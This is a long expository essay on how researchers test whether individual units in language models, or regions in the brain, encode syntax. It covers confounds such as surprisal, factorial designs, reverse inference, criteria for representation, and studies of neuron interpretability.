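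Combining measures doesn't solve the problem. Wang and Buschmeier's score averages the tree's depth and the ratio of total words to words with dependents. With their convention of adding a root above the main verb, both relative-clause sentences score 3.25. In *Ling-CL*, Elgaar and Amiri (2023) collected 241 indices of linguistic complexity and, because many were strongly correlated, selected 16 to represent the rest. Most of the 16 concern vocabulary or parts of speech, and only the number of clauses per sentence directly measures structure.

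A single score for a sentence also doesn't show at which word a unit should respond. *Modeling structure-building in the brain with CCG parsing and large language models* (Stanojević, Brennan and colleagues, 2023) instead counts the steps a parser takes at each word. A parser is a program that works out a sentence's structure. A top-down parser adds a phrase to the tree when the phrase begins, and a bottom-up parser adds it when the phrase is complete. In the object-clause sentence, the top-down parser builds three of the ten phrases at the first word and one at the sixth, *attacked*. The bottom-up parser builds none at the first word and four at *attacked*. In the subject-clause sentence, the bottom-up parser builds five at the sixth word, *senator*. A unit whose activation followed the number of completed phrases would therefore be more active at the sixth word of the simpler, subject-clause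 sentence than at the sixth word of the object-clause sentence.

### The reporter sentences, word by word

| Version | Words 1–3 | Word 4 | Word 5 | Word 6 | Words 7–9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject clause | The reporter that | attacked | the | senator | admitted the error |
| Object clause | The reporter that | the | senator | attacked | admitted the error |

Both versions use the same words, so they match exactly in word frequency. But the words at positions four to six are in a different order, and *admitted* follows a noun in one version and a verb in the other.

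The two sentences also describe different events, and swapping the nouns in one doesn't make the events the same. In *The senator that the reporter attacked admitted the error*, the reporter is again the attacker, but now the senator admits the error.

Surprisal depends on context, so the same word can be more surprising in one version than in the other. After *The reporter that the senator*, a verb is very likely. After *The reporter that*, the next word could be a verb, an article, a pronoun or a name. Suppose a model gives *attacked* a probability of 1/64 in the first context and 1/256 in the second. Its surprisal is then 6 bits in the object version and 8 bits in the subject version, so the embedded verb is less surprising in the more complex sentence. In the object version, surprisal may be higher earlier, at *the*, if the model has learned that a verb usually follows *reporter that*.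 A researcher can get the actual probabilities from the model's output.

The versions also differ in memory load. After *senator* in the object version, two nouns still lack their verbs, while the subject version never has more than one such noun. A person or an LSTM has to keep both nouns in memory. A transformer can instead retrieve *reporter* through attention, so distance may affect it less, although some of its units may still track how many nouns lack verbs.

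### What matching can remove

Matching works well for properties of single words, such as length and frequency. A researcher can also repeat every pair with *reporter* and *senator* swapped, so that each noun is the attacker equally often in both clause types. This prevents a unit that responds to attacks by senators from being mistaken for a syntax unit. However, the first person mentioned is still always the attacker in subject clauses and the victim in object clauses. Such roles may matter to human readers beyond their effect on predictability. Huber, Sauppe and colleagues (2024), in *Surprisal From Language Models Can Predict ERPs in Processing Predicate-Argument Structures*, conclude that surprisal predicts the brain's electrical responses to these structures only in combination with a preference for agents, the participants who act.

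Surprisal is harder to match. One could keep only the pairs in which *admitted* is equally surprising in both versions, but the remaining object clauses would probably have predictable content, such as *the suspect that the police arrested*. They might then differ in meaning from the subject clauses.

Each remaining difference provides an alternative explanation for a unit that is more active on object clauses:

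| Difference | The unit may respond to | A sentence that would test this |
|---|---|---|
| Word at position six | any verb | The reporter attacked the senator. |
| Word before *admitted* | a verb right after another verb | The reporter that left admitted the error. |
| Who acts | a first-mentioned person who is the victim | The reporter that was attacked by the senator admitted the error. |
| Surprisal | any unexpected word | The reporter admitted the giraffe. |
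| Memory load | a noun that waits a long time for its verb | The reporter from the paper in the capital admitted the error. |

If the unit responds as strongly to the test sentence as to object clauses, memory load becomes a more likely explanation. But memory load is a confound only under some definitions of complexity. If researchers define complexity as dependency distance, the distance between grammatically related words, then a unit that responds to long distances is responding to complexity itself.

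### Pure insertion

Even if complex and simple sentences were perfectly matched in everything but syntax, comparing them would still rely on pure insertion, the assumption that adding a process leaves the others unchanged. In *Modules and brain mapping*, Friston and Price (2011) describe the belief that an activation belongs to the added process as the first misconception of early brain imaging, and one that they shared.

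In *The trouble with cognitive subtraction* (1996), Friston and colleagues had criticised the assumption, using an experiment on naming objects. Part of the lower temporal lobe responded when people recognised objects, and the size of this response depended strongly on whether they also retrieved the objects' names. But retrieving the sound of a word did not activate the region by itself. They concluded that the region does take part in retrieving names when people name objects, which an experiment that tested retrieval only on its own would have missed.

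A transformer applies the same layers to every word of every sentence, so a complex sentence can only change the values those layers compute. Suppose a unit responds whenever a noun is the subject of a verb. It will respond to *senator* in the object version and not in the subject version. But it also responds to subjects in simple sentences, so it has no special connection with complexity.

In the human brain, a response to complexity could also come from whatever directs the processing. Van der Velde (2022) explains several imaging results this way in *Sentences as connection paths*. In his simulated network, temporary connections between words represent a sentence's structure, and separate control signals determine which connections form. He attributes the effects of complexity to control of the network rather than to the sentence structures. The simulations show how activity can rise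 with complexity outside the parts that represent structure, but they don't establish that the brain works this way.

### Two properties at once

A factorial design varies two properties independently, so a researcher can test whether the effect of one depends on the other. The invented averages below are one unit's responses to subject and object clauses, each with a common verb such as *attacked* or a rarer one such as *rebuked*.

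| | Subject clause | Object clause | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common verb | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Rare verb | 1.6 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Difference | 0.6 | 1.2 | |

The average effect of clause type is (0.4 + 1.0)/2, or 0.7. The average effect of verb rarity is (0.6 + 1.2)/2, or 0.9, so the unit responds more strongly to rare verbs than to object clauses. The interaction, which Friston and Price define as "a difference in a difference", is 1.0 − 0.4, or 0.6. An ordinary contrast would have found an effect of 0.4 with only common verbs and 1.0 with only rare verbs, but neither number measures a separate syntactic process.

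An MLP neuron can produce an interaction by itself, even if the two processes involved don't influence each other. Suppose its input sum is −0.5 for a subject clause with a common verb, and that an object clause and a rare verb each add 0.4. The four sums are −0.5, −0.1, −0.1 and 0.3. If the neuron turns negative values into zero, its activations are 0, 0, 0 and 0.3. The two effects on its input add up, but the neuron responds only when both are present. A contrast between subject and object clauses that used only common verbs would therefore find no difference.

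*The Neural Bases of Sentence Comprehension* (Keller, Carpenter and Just, 2001) used a similar design with people, crossing syntactic complexity with word frequency. Another brain-imaging study, *Dissociable patterns of brain activity during comprehension*, crossed subject and object relative clauses with three speech rates. Object clauses activated the left inferior frontal cortex at all three rates, while fast speech activated other frontal regions regardless of clause type. General difficulty therefore probably doesn't explain the whole effect of object clauses, but surprisal and the roles of the nouns still might.

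Friston and Price distinguish designs that add a process by changing the task from designs that keep the task the same and vary several properties of the stimuli. The second kind does not require pure insertion. It suits language models well because a model that generates text has the same task for every sentence, which is to predict the next word.

Another option is what *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* calls a cognitive overlap design, in which the conditions engage similar processes but have different inputs and outputs. In a language model, one might look for units that respond both to object relatives and to other complex constructions with different words and word orders. This would rule out units that respond to a feature specific to one construction, but not units that respond to surprisal if all the constructions are surprising.

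### More than two levels

Researchers can also compare several sets of sentences of increasing complexity instead of two. Just and colleagues did this in 1996 with fifteen people, using the first three kinds of sentence in the table of measures. The participants read four or five sentences of one kind in a row and answered a true-or-false question after each. A voxel counted as active if its response exceeded its resting level with a t-value above 4.5.

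In Wernicke's area, in the left temporal lobe, the number of active voxels increased significantly from conjoined clauses to subject relatives, and again from subject relatives to object relatives. Of the four measures in the table, only dependency distance also increases at both steps. For Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, the researchers relied on extra scans of five participants. In those scans, the signal rose from 1.8% above rest for the simplest sentences to 1.97% for the most complex. This increase was statistically significant, but the test treated voxels as separate observations, so the result is weak evidence about people other than these five.

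A series is more convincing than a single contrast because a confound has to increase at both steps to explain the result. Several confounds do increase at both steps here. Processing times and errors also rose with complexity in the twelve participants for whom Just and colleagues recorded them. They therefore interpret the result as an effect of computational demand, and say that the temporal region may handle syntax, the roles of the participants, reference, sound or some combination of these. They also report that the additional voxels lay in or next to the areas already active on simpler sentences. A small increase in activation throughout an area pushes more voxels past a fixed threshold, even if no part of the area has taken on a new function.

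Testing more levels can also reveal that the response doesn't simply increase. In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (2024), Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues measured brain responses to 1,000 varied sentences and trained a model to predict them from the activations of a GPT language model. They then used the trained model to select new sentences that should produce especially strong or weak responses. The first stage had five participants, and the new sentences had the predicted effects in three others, according to MIT News' *Complex, unfamiliar sentences make the brain’s language network work harder*.

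Tuckute and colleagues compared the sentences on 11 properties and identified surprisal and well-formedness as key determinants of the response. Very plain sentences, such as *We were sitting on the couch*, produced weak responses, and so did nonsensical strings of words. The strongest responses were to sentences that made some sense but took effort, such as *Jiffy Lube of — of therapies, yes*. That example has no subordinate clause and isn't complex by any measure in the table. Because the response rises and then falls from plain sentences to nonsense, a contrast between two levels could give a positive difference, a negative one or none, depending on which levels the researcher chose.

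### Nonsense words

Another possible control is the jabberwocky sentence, which Fedorenko's group used in 2010. *The florp that the dax blicked zarmed the wug* has the same form as the object version, but readers have no expectations about what florps and daxes do to each other. *Neuroscience of Syntax* (Fedorenko, 2025) reports that areas throughout the brain's language network respond more strongly to such sentences than to lists of nonsense words, so their responses to sentences don't depend entirely on familiar word meanings.

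Nonsense words are a less clean control in a language model. The model will split most of them into several tokens and assign low probability to many of those tokens, so a unit that normally responds to object clauses may fail to respond for unrelated reasons. Nonsense sentences also still convey who did what to whom, since the dax is clearly the one that blicked the florp. Replacing the words with other real words, as Kryvosheieva's group did in one control, avoids the strange tokens but brings meaning back.

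### Regression on surprisal

Language areas can respond more strongly to a surprising sentence even when its structure is no more complex. *Sentence processing is modulated by the current linguistic environment*, an fMRI study, compared two ways of describing a transfer, as in *gave the book to Anna* and *gave Anna the book*. Activity in left frontal and temporal language areas increased when a verb that usually takes the first form appeared in the second. To show an effect of complexity, a response difference therefore needs to be larger than surprisal alone would explain.

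Researchers can test this with regression. For a unit in a language model, the equation might be

activation = b0 + b1 × parser steps + b2 × surprisal + b3 × log frequency + error

The coefficient b1 estimates how much the activation changes with each additional parser step when surprisal and frequency stay the same. This method doesn't require matched pairs, so the researcher can use ordinary text.

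Stanojević and colleagues applied the method to fMRI recordings of 20 people listening to *The Little Prince*. They took surprisal from Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and included word frequency, loudness and pitch as controls. They counted parser steps under both a standard phrase-structure grammar and combinatory categorial grammar (CCG). CCG allows a parser to treat *Mary reads* as a unit, a sentence that still lacks a noun phrase on its right.

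They fitted the regression to about 13 minutes of data from each person and tested it on the next 13. They measured each predictor's contribution by shifting its values in time, out of line with the story, and checking how much the prediction error increased. Summed over the cortex, the increase was 0.489 for the two CCG predictors and 0.36 for the two phrase-structure predictors. The better of the CCG predictors contributed more than surprisal in several regions, including the left posterior temporal lobe, while surprisal contributed more in the upper temporal lobes on both sides.

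This is good evidence that predictability does not fully explain the effect of structure in the brain. But Stanojević and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the separate locations, because their comparison isolates only each predictor's independent contribution, and surprisal correlated with activity over a much wider area. They also used a single story for both fitting and testing.

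A surprisal covariate controls only for the surprisal it measures. *Distinguishing Syntactic Operations in the Brain* tested two measures of structure with frequency and surprisal as covariates, but took surprisal from a trigram model, which predicts each word from only the previous two. At *admitted* in the object version, a trigram model uses only *senator attacked*, so its surprisal cannot reflect the fact that *reporter* still needs a verb. Any effect of that expectation remains in the data, and a regression may attribute it to structure. Researchers studying language models can avoid this problem by using the model's own surprisal.

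Controlling for surprisal can remove a real effect of syntax, because surprisal partly reflects structure. Slaats and Martin (2025), in *What's Surprising About Surprisal*, trained one LSTM on sentences from a small artificial grammar and another on the same sentences with the words scrambled. On new sentences, average surprisal was 1.86 bits for the first and 2.88 for the second. With English film subtitles, the averages were 6.42 and 7.00. The paired networks' surprisal values still correlated above 0.9, which Slaats and Martin attribute mainly to word frequency.

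In a language model, the connection is also causal. A unit that tracks the open clause at *senator* may help the model predict a verb, and so lower the surprisal of *attacked*. If the unit remains active at *attacked*, a regression with surprisal as a covariate will assign part of its response to surprisal. A positive b1 is then evidence that the unit responds to structure beyond what predictability explains, but a b1 near zero could mean that the unit's syntactic information is useful for prediction.

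### Is any brain region selective for syntax?

A brain region that responded to syntax but not to word meaning would at least be a precedent for the kind of syntax unit the 2023 rule is meant to find. Researchers disagree about whether such a region exists. One influential proposal put syntax in or near Broca's area, and some versions held that the region responded selectively to it. Fedorenko argues that no language area is selective for syntax. In her account, every part of the language network responds to structure, word meaning and the sounds within words, and damage to any part leads to similar difficulties in understanding syntax. She also cites evidence that these areas respond separately to surprisal and to the memory demands of linking distant words.

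The result from Stanojević and colleagues is compatible with this, because a region where parser steps improve the prediction more than surprisal does may still respond to surprisal and to word meaning. Others propose instead that frontal regions support the production of syntax and temporal regions its comprehension, mainly because damage to the two areas tends to have different effects. Fedorenko objects that such damage often includes neighbouring areas for articulating and perceiving speech.

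Her conclusion concerns whole brain areas, and she leaves open whether single cells or groups of neurons are selective. She also says that in modern language models the same units process word meanings and build sentence structure, but the article reports no experiment testing this. A researcher could test it by comparing two response differences in each unit. The difference between nonsense sentences and nonsense lists reflects structure, and the difference between lists of real words and lists of nonsense words reflects word meaning and familiarity.

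## Does responding to syntax mean encoding syntax?

Suppose a unit passes every check so far. It is more active on object clauses than on subject clauses, the difference reappears with new sentences, and neither surprisal nor word choice explains it. Under the 2023 rule, this unit encodes syntactic information. Researchers use "encode" for at least three claims, and a response difference supports some of them much better than others.

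### Three meanings of "encode"

The weakest claim is that the unit's activation correlates with a syntactic property. A response difference is such a correlation, so the 2023 rule, read this way, would be true by definition and would only restate the measurement.

A stronger claim is that the property can be read from the activation. Researchers test this with probes, and *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) states a strong form of the assumption behind them, that a model represents a property if and only if a probe can consistently predict it from the model's internal vectors. With one unit and two kinds of sentence, the simplest probe is a cutoff, which labels a sentence "object clause" whenever the activation is above some value. If the two kinds are equally common and their activations follow bell curves of equal spread, the best cutoff is right 52% of the time when the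 effect size d is 0.1, 69% when d is 1, and 93% when d is 3. A unit's response can therefore differ significantly between the two kinds of sentence without being a useful predictor of which kind a sentence is.

Even if we can read the contrasted property perfectly from a unit's activation, this shows only that the activation carries information about that property. For example, a unit could always be high on object clauses and always low on subject clauses. If we add the two reporter sentences with the nouns swapped, the reporter is the attacker in one subject clause (*The reporter that attacked the senator*) and one object clause (*The senator that the reporter attacked*). The senator is also the attacker in one clause of each type. We can therefore tell the clause type from the unit's activation every time, but not who attacked whom.

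The strongest claim is that the rest of the model uses the activation as a sign of the property. For instance, later layers might assign more probability to a verb when the unit is active. But they might also not use the unit at all, or use it for something else that correlates with object clauses. People who ask what a unit is for usually want to know how the model uses it, and neither a correlation nor a readout is enough to establish that.

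Philosophers disagree about which of these claims amounts to representation. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a long tradition that explains representation in terms of carrying information, as smoke carries information about fire and a thermometer about temperature. If representing is just carrying information, a successful probe is direct evidence of it. But for the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so. If representing were carrying information in this sense, nothing could represent the world wrongly. Looser notions of information, such as correlation, avoid this problem, because a thermometer's readings can be correlated with the temperature even if some of them are wrong.

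### Harding's three criteria

The most detailed attempt to turn these ideas into tests for language models comes from Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. She asks three things of a pattern of activations, meaning the activations that a part of the model takes across all the inputs of some task:

- Information: the pattern carries information about the property.
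- Use: the model uses that information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: the activation on a particular input could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

Harding treats them as building blocks that different theories can adapt, rather than as a strict definition.

She tests for information with a probe. Let Z be the property and h the activations. The information that h carries about Z is the drop in uncertainty about Z when one learns h:

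I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

If subject and object clauses are equally common, H(Z) is one bit. A probe's loss is the average surprisal of the correct label under its predictions, and it can't be lower than H(Z | h). So if the loss is 0.84 bits, the activations carry at least 0.16 bits of information about clause type, roughly as much as a unit with an effect size of 1.

This applies only to the whole pattern. A single activation of 1.4 is uninformative unless we know the unit's activations on other sentences, just as a message is informative only to someone who can decode it.

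To test for use, Harding would reduce the information the activations carry about the property, without changing anything else in them, and check whether the model's performance worsens in the expected way. Her example is *The man with the children ... at us*, where BERT correctly gives *waves* a higher probability than *wave* in the gap. Suppose researchers remove the information about whether the nouns are singular or plural, and BERT then gives the two verb forms equal probability. This suggests that BERT used the number information, but the intervention may also have scrambled any information the same activations carried about which words depend on which, and that could explain the failure instead.

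The kind of damage matters for the same reason. If a model that assigned 99% to *is* and 1% to *are* now assigns 50% to each, it has probably lost information about number. If it instead assigns 99% to *was* and 1% to *were*, its performance is worse, but this isn't evidence that it used those activations for number.

The test for misrepresentation is whether correcting an activation also corrects the model's error. Harding imagines a version of BERT that wrongly judges *John danced waltzes across the room* to be ungrammatical, perhaps because some activation marks *waltzes* as a verb. If changing the activation to mark *waltzes* as a noun, and changing nothing else, makes BERT accept the sentence, then the activation had misrepresented the word.

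Nobody can carry out these tests exactly, because a researcher can't probe for every other property and doesn't know how the later layers decode the information. Harding uses probes as stand-ins for the later layers and describes the tests as ideals that experiments approximate to different degrees. The strength of the evidence for a representation then depends on how many probes the researcher trained and how well the intervention preserved other properties.

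*Representation in large language models* (2025) offers a rival account and objects to two parts of Harding's. It accepts that tying representation to a task is reasonable for Harding's practical purposes, but holds that a general account should avoid it. It also objects to the misrepresentation criterion. Harding wants representation to explain a model's successes and misrepresentation to explain its failures. The paper argues that neither explains anything by itself, so the possibility of error doesn't belong in a list of criteria for diagnosing representation. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which is about beliefs rather than grammar, also finds the misrepresentation criterion redundant for its purposes, but has counterparts to Harding's information and use criteria.

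The disagreement about error matters little for the 2023 rule, because on either view a response difference is evidence about what information a unit carries and doesn't test whether the model uses that information. The disagreement about tasks matters more in practice. A model might use a unit to choose between *waves* and *wave* but ignore it when answering a question about the same sentence. On Harding's account, the claim "this unit represents number" is incomplete unless it names the task, and Wang and colleagues don't specify one.

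### Reverse inference

A researcher who concludes that a unit handles syntax because it responds to a syntactic contrast is reasoning backwards from a response to its cause. Neuroscientists call this reverse inference, and Russell Poldrack published an influential critique of it in 2006.

*How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* uses the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain, to illustrate the problem. Pictures of fearful faces reliably activate it, but so do learning, surprise and attention, so its activity doesn't show that a person is looking at a fearful face. *When fixing problems kills personal development*, a brain-imaging study that defends its own use of reverse inference, describes a similar error about the anterior cingulate cortex. Early experiments found that this region responds to conflict between competing thoughts, and many papers then took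 its activity as a sign of conflict. Later work showed that physical or mental effort activates it even without conflict.

*Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* writes the inference as Bayes' rule:

P(process | activation) = P(activation | process) × P(process) / P(activation)

The experiment with fearful faces estimates P(activation | process), and the reverse inference needs P(process | activation). The two can be very different.

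In a language model, "process" becomes "the unit handles syntax" and "activation" becomes "the unit passes the contrast". Suppose that 100 of 10,000 units, or 1%, handle syntax, and that 90% of these pass the contrast, along with 10% of the other units. Then 90 syntax units and 990 others pass. Under these assumptions, the 2023 rule would select 1,080 units, of which only 90, or about 8%, handle syntax.

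The other 990 units respond to object clauses because of something else they do, such as tracking unusual word orders. Their responses aren't statistical accidents, so more data won't remove them and will probably let more units like them pass. If every unit passed, the figure would fall to 1%, the same as for a unit picked at random.

The table shows what raises the figure.

| Units that handle syntax | Of these, share that pass | Of the others, share that pass | Passing units that handle syntax |
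|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 10% | 8% |
| 1% | 100% | 10% | 9% |
| 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 1% | 90% | 1% | 48% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.1% | 90% |

Making the contrast more sensitive barely raises the share of passing units that encode syntax. Searching a better pool of candidates, such as only the layers where earlier experiments found syntactic information, raises it a lot. Reducing how many other units pass raises it most, and researchers can do this by requiring a unit to pass several contrasts. If 90% of the units that encode syntax and 10% of the others pass each contrast, the share rises to 45% with two contrasts and 88% with three. This calculation assumes that the contrasts fail independently, which they won't if they share a confound such as surprisal.

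Poldrack's critique led some researchers to reject every reverse inference. *When fixing problems kills personal development* calls this too pessimistic, and the last row of the table supports that view. If almost nothing except syntax makes a unit respond, its response is good evidence of syntax. The inference is also stronger when the task leaves few plausible processes, because, as *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* notes, the probability of a process always depends on the task.

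The defence is weakest where a region serves many functions. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* makes this objection to a theory of moral judgment that relies on brain scans, because the regions involved also take part in many other processes. One response is to analyse many tasks together. *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* combines data from different brain-imaging studies and tests whether activity patterns predict which mental functions a task involved. A region that is active in most tasks adds little to such a prediction, even if it responds strongly to one of them.

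### Why one contrast can't show selectivity

The defence of reverse inference relies on selectivity, the degree to which a unit responds to one property and not to others. A single contrast measures the response to only one property. Suppose two neurons are each 0.7 more active on object clauses than on subject clauses. The first responds equally to rare and common words, to questions and statements, and to English and French. The second is 3.0 more active on French than on English. The clause contrast gives the same result for both, but the second neuron mainly detects French, or something more common in French text.

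Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. Such units are unsurprising on Harding's account, since she points out that one pattern of activations can carry information about several properties even if they are uncorrelated.

No finite set of contrasts can rule out every other property, so a unit can only be called selective relative to the alternatives tested. For instance, the comparisons by Duan and colleagues and by Kryvosheieva and colleagues can show that a unit responds more strongly to one kind of grammatical error than to another, but not that it responds more strongly to grammar than to French text.

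### Testing the methods on a microprocessor

It is hard to count how often these inferences go wrong in a brain or a language model, because nobody knows the correct answers. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by applying the methods of neuroscience to a chip that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a processor from the 1970s, and treated three video games (*Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*) as its behaviours.

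One of Jonas and Kording's analyses closely resembles measuring a response difference. They recorded how often each transistor switched and compared this with the brightness of the pixel the game had just drawn. Some transistors responded clearly more at certain brightnesses, much as neurons in the visual system do. But each transistor performs a tiny step of general-purpose arithmetic or control, and none is dedicated to brightness. Jonas and Kording concluded that their methods found structure in the data without revealing how the processor works.

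Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, retells an earlier parable from biology in which a biologist tries to understand how a radio works by removing one transistor from each of a hundred radios and noting which ones buzz. An engineer would instead trace the components and draw the circuit.

Units with a recognisable function are more plausible in a language model than in the 6502. Engineers designed the chip to run any program, so anything specific to a game is in the game's code, and there is no reason to expect a transistor to specialise in brightness. Training, by contrast, adjusts a language model's weights to predict text, and a unit that specialises in some feature of text may reduce the model's errors.

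This reply raises the prior in Bayes' rule, the share of units that handle syntax, perhaps from nearly zero to 1% or 10%, but it doesn't change how many other units pass. The chip experiment still shows that a component can have a clear, repeatable preference for a property it has nothing to do with.

### A neuron with three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found a similar problem in BERT. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, they looked for the meaning of a neuron, here one of the 768 dimensions of BERT's final layer, by collecting the sentences that activated it most. They took these from four datasets with 624,712 sentences in all.

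The sentences that most activated neuron 221 differed by source. Among Quora questions, they were about the meaning of songs, such as one about Johnny Cash. Among Wikipedia passages, they described historical events and began with a date. Among sentences from novels, they described someone taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. A search of Quora alone would have made the neuron look like a detector of song titles, or of questions about what songs mean.

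Neuron 221 was not unusual, since each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average across the four datasets. Two people independently looked for a common pattern in sets of ten sentences. Both found one in 80% of the sets that strongly activated a neuron, but in only 14% of randomly chosen sets. They both also found one in 82% of the sets for random directions, which are arbitrary weighted combinations of all 768 neurons. A clear pattern is therefore no evidence that BERT uses that particular neuron as a unit of meaning.

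Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to two causes. Each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's space of possible activations, and within each region similar sentences lie close together. The sentences farthest along any direction will therefore probably resemble each other, but in a way that depends on the region. They also found some patterns that held more widely. For about a quarter of word-neuron pairs, the word became steadily more or less common within a single dataset as the neuron's activation increased. Only 7.4% of pairs showed such a pattern in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages.

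The study used top-activating sentences rather than average differences, and fully analysed only the final layer. Its lesson probably also applies to contrasts, because sentences built from one template vary much less than sentences from Quora. A unit that separates object from subject clauses about reporters and senators may separate something else in recipes or legal contracts.

Some neurons may be less prone to the illusion. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied neurons that each promote a particular next token, and argued that their role should stay the same across contexts. The sentences that activated them most came from at least two parts of a varied text collection. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still arise if a neuron reached its highest activations in only one kind of text.

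### Information that is readable and information that is used

In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) measured how much the neurons from which a property can be read differ from the neurons a model uses. They worked mainly with M-BERT, a multilingual version of BERT, and ranked its 768 dimensions by relevance to attributes such as tense, number and gender, in nine languages and at three layers.

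They compared three rankings. Two came from probes, one of which used a weighted sum of activations while the other modelled the activations as bell curves. The third ranking used no probe. For an attribute with two values, it was the absolute difference between a neuron's averages:

r = |average for one value − average for the other|

This is the absolute value of a response difference. The top neurons on this ranking partly overlapped across languages. For grammatical number at layer 7, Spanish and French shared 70 of their top 100 neurons, compared with 13 expected by chance.

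The bell-curve probe usually predicted the attributes best, especially from a few neurons, but it also tended to memorise which label went with which word. In some cases, one probe with a random or deliberately reversed neuron ranking was more accurate than the other probe with its best ranking. High accuracy can therefore depend more on the probe than on the choice of neurons.

To find out which neurons M-BERT uses, Antverg and Belinkov changed the activations of the top-ranked neurons and observed which words the model produced. For tense, they shifted each neuron from its present-tense average towards its past-tense average, with larger shifts for higher-ranked neurons. Ideally, this would change only the verb's tense, turning *sleeps* into *slept*. If *makes* became *prepared*, the neurons had affected more than tense.

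Ranking neurons by the simple difference in averages usually worked best on this test, and with fewer neurons. For Spanish gender at layer 2, shifting the top 50 neurons in this ranking gave the right word in the wrong gender 37% of the time. The bell-curve probe's ranking needed 80 neurons to reach 25%. The ranking that was best for reading information out was therefore worse at finding the information the model used.

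This is encouraging for contrasts, but the experiment also shows their limits. Shifting the 50 neurons changed the model's output in 49% of cases, so in about 12% of cases the change went beyond gender. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that choosing neurons by their difference in averages also tends to select ones that the model uses for other attributes. The shifts were up to eight times the difference between the two averages, which may push neurons to values that ordinary text never produces. In a second model, XLM-R, the weighted-sum probe's ranking did about as well.

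All these attributes belong to single words. A ranking that finds neurons for the gender of a Spanish noun may work less well for the structure of a clause, where the information is spread over several words. The results also concern groups of at least 30 neurons, so they don't show that any one neuron encodes gender.

### "All" and "only"

If a description of a neuron is correct, the neuron should be active on everything the description covers and on nothing else. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe about 300,000 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested both conditions for 300 of these descriptions, all from the 0.6% that GPT-4 scored highest.

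For each description, they generated words and phrases that fitted it, put them into sentences, and recorded whether the neuron was active. They also searched a large body of text for items that activated the neuron, and checked whether those items fitted the description. On average, a neuron was active on only 64% of the items that fitted its description, and only half of the items that activated it fitted the description. One neuron's description was "reflexive pronouns related to people or entities". It was active on *They blamed themselves for the failure*, but it did not respond to *herself* in *She prepared herself for the interview*, and it was also active in a sentence about twisting a doorknob.

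The descriptions had scored well because the scoring used only ten text samples per neuron, five with its highest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001". The mistake would be detected only if a sample contained "2001", which is unlikely. Their own test is strict in one respect, because it counts any activation above zero, however weak.

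A response difference is a weaker requirement than either prediction. A neuron might have an activation of 10 on one in ten object clauses and zero on everything else. With 100 sentences of each kind, its averages would be 1.0 and 0, and Welch's t would be 3.3, which is significant for a single test even though the neuron doesn't respond to 90% of object clauses. Averages can't distinguish this neuron from one that responds moderately to all of them, so a researcher has to look at the individual sentences.

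Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses what its neurons represent, by replacing their activations with those from a different input. If some neurons represent the year, then replacing their activations on *The year after 2023 is* with those from *The year after 2000 is* should make the model continue with 2001. On most tasks, choosing neurons by GPT-4's descriptions worked about as well as choosing them at random. Choosing neurons that were active on the relevant words and inactive on others worked far better. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons on this measure accounted for 80% of the effect.

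That agrees with Antverg and Belinkov's finding that simply comparing activations is a good way to choose a group of neurons. But the groups contained hundreds of neurons, and Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour as predicted.

### Neurons for nouns and verbs

A more recent study selected neurons from the start by their contribution to the output. Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, looked for neurons tied to grammatical categories in Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each. They gave the model unfinished sentences from the British National Corpus where the next word should clearly be a noun, a verb, an adjective or an adverb.

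They chose against using raw activations, which they considered an unreliable guide to a neuron's importance. Instead they computed an attribution score, which estimates how much the neuron contributes to the model's prediction. With a for the neuron's activation and P for the probability of the predicted output, the score is

score = (a/10) × (sum of the slopes of P at a/10, 2a/10, ..., a)

The slope is the rate at which P changes as the activation changes. Adding up the slopes from zero to a gives approximately P(a) − P(0), which is how much the probability would fall if the neuron's activation were zero.

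For each sentence, the researchers kept the top 5% of neurons in every layer, then counted how often each neuron made the top 5% for each category. The neurons that did so most often became the candidates, 6,623 across all layers. A chi-squared test, which compares these counts with those expected if the category made no difference, narrowed the candidates to 5,228 "key" neurons, or 1.1% of all neurons.

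A classifier then predicted the category of the next word in new sentences, based on which of the key neurons were among the top contributors. It was right 84% of the time on average across layers, and 91% in the last layer, where it used only 97 neurons. Always guessing the most common category would be right about 42% of the time. Disabling all the key neurons changed the category of the model's next word in 41.2% of cases on average, compared with 3.6% when the same number of random neurons were disabled. Saki Norouzi and colleagues conclude that some neurons are functionally specialised and play a crucial role in encoding grammatical information.

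The results are good evidence that these neurons affect the model's output, which comparing activations would not have shown. The evidence that they encode grammatical categories is weaker. The classifier's input comes from scores that depend on the model's prediction, so knowing which neurons contributed most to it should reveal a lot about the predicted word. That may also be why accuracy rises from 73% in the first five layers to 92% in the last five, which are closest to the output.

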